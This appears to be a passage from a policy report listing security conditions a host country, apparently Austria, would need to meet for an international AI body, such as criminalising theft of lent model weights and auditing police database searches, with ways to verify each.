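| To make spying on the body a crime, including theft of weights that a foreign company has lent it | Read the law in force, and get the justice ministry's written answer on two or three invented cases |
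| To refuse or expel intelligence officers who target the body | Yearly figures on refusals and expulsions, with a confidential briefing on cases that concern the body |
| To pass threat warnings to a named security officer within hours | Unannounced drills with a harmless test message, timed from start to finish |
| To record and review every official search for the body's staff in police databases | An outside auditor, who also plants a few invented names and sees whether anyone looks them up |
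| To vet local suppliers using intelligence, not only the suppliers' own statements | The auditor reads a sample of the files |
| To leave the body's rented data centre and sealed drives alone | Treaty wording that names both, and a trial shipment through customs |
| To keep partner services' trust | Confidential answers from several developers' governments on whether they would send it a warning about a spy |

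Austria's draft espionage law would partly meet the condition on criminal law if parliament passes it. The database check, aimed at insiders like Ott, costs little. Most of the other conditions need little more than a willing ministry and a few people authorized to see files.

The trust of partner services is the hardest to verify, because governments may answer politely and still withhold the warning. The body would learn more from what they do. If a developer's government advises against sending weights to the city, the body should conclude that the trust is lacking and test over a remote connection.
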